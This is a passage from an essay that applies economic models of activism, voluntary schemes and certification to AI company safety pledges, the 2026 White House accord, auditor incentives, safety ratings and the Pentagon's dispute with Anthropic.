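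A company gives up nothing by making a conditional pledge as long as the condition looks out of reach. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who sees "zero chance" of a slowdown and doubts that Elon Musk would ever agree to one. It also notes that Anthropic had filed for its share offering only days before, and that sceptics read its warnings as business strategy. Heidy Khlaaf, of the research group AI Now, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that even Anthropic's first safety policy had focused on distant catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots already do, and that the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

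Amodei defends the change as flexibility that the company needed. What Anthropic does to bring about the condition is one sign of whether he means the conditional pledge. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described steps that Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the principles include outside evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's access, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The example calls for inspectors like these because they could shorten the time it takes to discover a cheat.

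OpenAI has also moved towards a joint slowdown. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls the agreement between the major developers a rare moment, though other forces were still pushing for acceleration. A private agreement could conflict with the same competition law that worried the chemical and clothing industries, which gives the companies a reason to want a government involved. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for American support for an international effort.

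Individual companies still sometimes show restraint. Anthropic held back Mythos from the public because the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Altman said that OpenAI had paused training after a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both decisions are consistent with the bargaining models, because a developer may gain by avoiding an accident that would harm it directly. But neither company had bound itself to do the same next time, and competition discourages binding promises more than one-off decisions like these.

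### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?*, November 2026.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know the standards.

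In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, one reason for a developer to join a voluntary scheme is that it can make a strict law less likely. Suppose the law would cost the developer 10 and has a 40 percent chance of passing. If the scheme costs 1 and lowers that chance to 20 percent, the developer's expected loss falls from 4 to 3, including the cost of the scheme. The scheme can have this effect without achieving much, as long as legislators and voters believe it achieves more.

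Some of the companies' lobbying fits this account. Calvin accused Anthropic of giving Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous AI system. Mowshowitz thought some of the bill's provisions were stronger than a rival proposal's and others were weaker. He was not convinced that it was better than no bill, because of the state laws it would displace. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

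But Anthropic also supported SB 53, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. A company trying to forestall strict rules would not do that. In Lyon and Salant's model, a firm that already bears the cost of good conduct wants a law that makes its rivals bear it too. That motive would explain Anthropic's support for SB 53, and a sincere belief in the law would explain it equally well.

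The accord also differs from the industry schemes in the models because the government helped to make it. A company might have signed to keep Congress from passing a strict law, or to stay on good terms with a president who had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In the first case, the company should do less once the danger of a law passes. In the second, it should do whatever the White House currently wants. Two months of deadlines are too short to show which motive a company had.

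The outside auditors have the same problem as any certifier paid by its clients. In the earlier example, a certifier with 100 clients did better by exposing a single cheating client if outsiders had more than a 1 percent chance of discovering a cover-up. If an auditor's only clients are the six companies in the accord, that chance has to be above one in six, because the auditor has fewer fees to lose. An auditor with a single client never gains by exposing it. Large accountancy firms, with thousands of other clients to lose, would have more reason to be honest, though they may know less about AI. A government could remove most of the problem by choosing the auditors or paying them from a common fund.

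### Grading what users cannot see

Someone who uses a chatbot every day can tell whether it writes well, but not whether its developer tested it properly for dangerous abilities or could stop it if it misbehaved. This makes safety work a credence attribute, and an unusually difficult one, because the developer may not know either. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company "is trying its best" but does not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe.

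In the certification example, the activist had to catch a share of cheats equal to the cost of good conduct divided by what an exposed cheat lost. If safety work costs a developer 4 and customers would pay 5 extra for it, a grader has to catch 80 percent of cheats. If customers would pay only 3 extra, no grader is accurate enough, because the developer would rather lose the premium than do the work. With the premium still at 3, a campaign that costs an exposed cheat another 6 lowers the required share to 44 percent. Many of the people at risk from an unsafe system never bought it, so the campaign may matter more here than the customers do.

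The best-known ratings are probably those in the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In the summer 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. These grades are well over a year old and depended heavily on what the companies chose to publish or tell the institute.

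The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, later signed the statement that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. The two judgements are compatible, since a C+ can be the best grade even if no company is safe. In the model of biased certifiers, a group that objects to all the leading developers has a motive to condemn them all alike and deny customers a better choice. Using outside experts may have helped the institute publish a ranking anyway, and a group that wants developers to compete on safety has to tell them who is ahead.

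Graders who rely on published documents see only what a company releases, and Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report with redactions. According to Mowshowitz, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Evaluators working inside the company could check much more, but they would depend on it for access. Like auditors who depend on a client's fees, they would have some reason to be polite.

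It is harder to say whether grades change anything. Customers who moved from ChatGPT to Claude were responding to a public quarrel about weapons and surveillance, and probably few of them had read a safety index. Businesses and governments could more easily act on grades, by requiring a minimum grade in their contracts. A useful test would be whether developers whose grades fall lose such contracts or change the practices that lowered the grade.

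### When the government punishes restraint

Regulators in the models either want firms to behave better or favour the industry and let firms do as they like. None punishes a firm for restricting how customers use its product. The Pentagon did this when it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on its usage limits.

The government argued that Anthropic could influence how its models behaved even after supplying them, and that this was a security risk. A federal appeals court accepted that argument by two votes to one in September 2026. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* in November 2026 and reported that the appeals ruling still stood.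 An elected government can also reasonably ask why a private supplier should decide what the armed forces may do within the law. Anthropic answered that some uses would undermine democratic values and that today's AI cannot safely handle others.

A punishment like this changes the result of the simplest game. In the first numerical example, the firm lost 4 by conceding and 6 if it faced a campaign, so a credible threat was enough to make it concede. If the government also fines the firm 3 for conceding, the firm loses 7 by conceding and 6 by refusing, so it refuses. The activist then has to threaten more harm or offer the firm something to make up the difference. QuitGPT in effect compensated Anthropic by sending it customers, although its organisers were trying to punish OpenAI.

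The models of regulator entry also give different predictions when the government opposes what activists want. In Egorov and Harstad's game, a firm has reason to give in because the regulator might otherwise impose the change at a higher cost. If the regulator might impose the opposite, the firm has more reason to wait, and a company that has already promised restraint may have to break its promise. Competition adds to the pressure, as when OpenAI took up the Pentagon's offer within hours. Activists may then achieve more by trying to change the government's policy than by pressing another company to defy it.

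### Harms too large for instalments

Most of the settlements in the models leave time to try again. Shavell and Spier's payments by instalment depend on having that time, as did RAN's settlement with Citigroup.

Some of the harms people fear from AI would not leave time for a long campaign. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. If a 10 percent risk is spread evenly over the decade, it comes to about 3 percent over three years, the time RAN's campaign took to make Citigroup give in. Marcus thinks extinction very unlikely, but he worries about engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure, which activists also could not undo by bargaining afterwards.

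The size of the harm also limits what any threat can achieve, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose releasing a new system would earn a company worth $1.5 trillion another $100 billion, but carries a 1 percent chance of doing $50 trillion of damage to the world. The expected damage is $500 billion, five times the gain. Even if such an accident were certain to destroy the company, its own expected loss would be only about $15 billion, so it would still expect to profit from the release. Its managers may hold back because they would be among the victims or because they care about the others, but the threat of a boycott or lawsuit after the accident couldn't make the release unprofitable.

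Activists would therefore have to penalize companies for taking the risk, before anyone knows whether the harm will happen. This is much harder than campaigning over dead dolphins or a collapsed factory, because the public has less visible harm to react to. Small accidents can help. Nobody was running a boycott over the Hugging Face breach, but Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and afterwards he said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.
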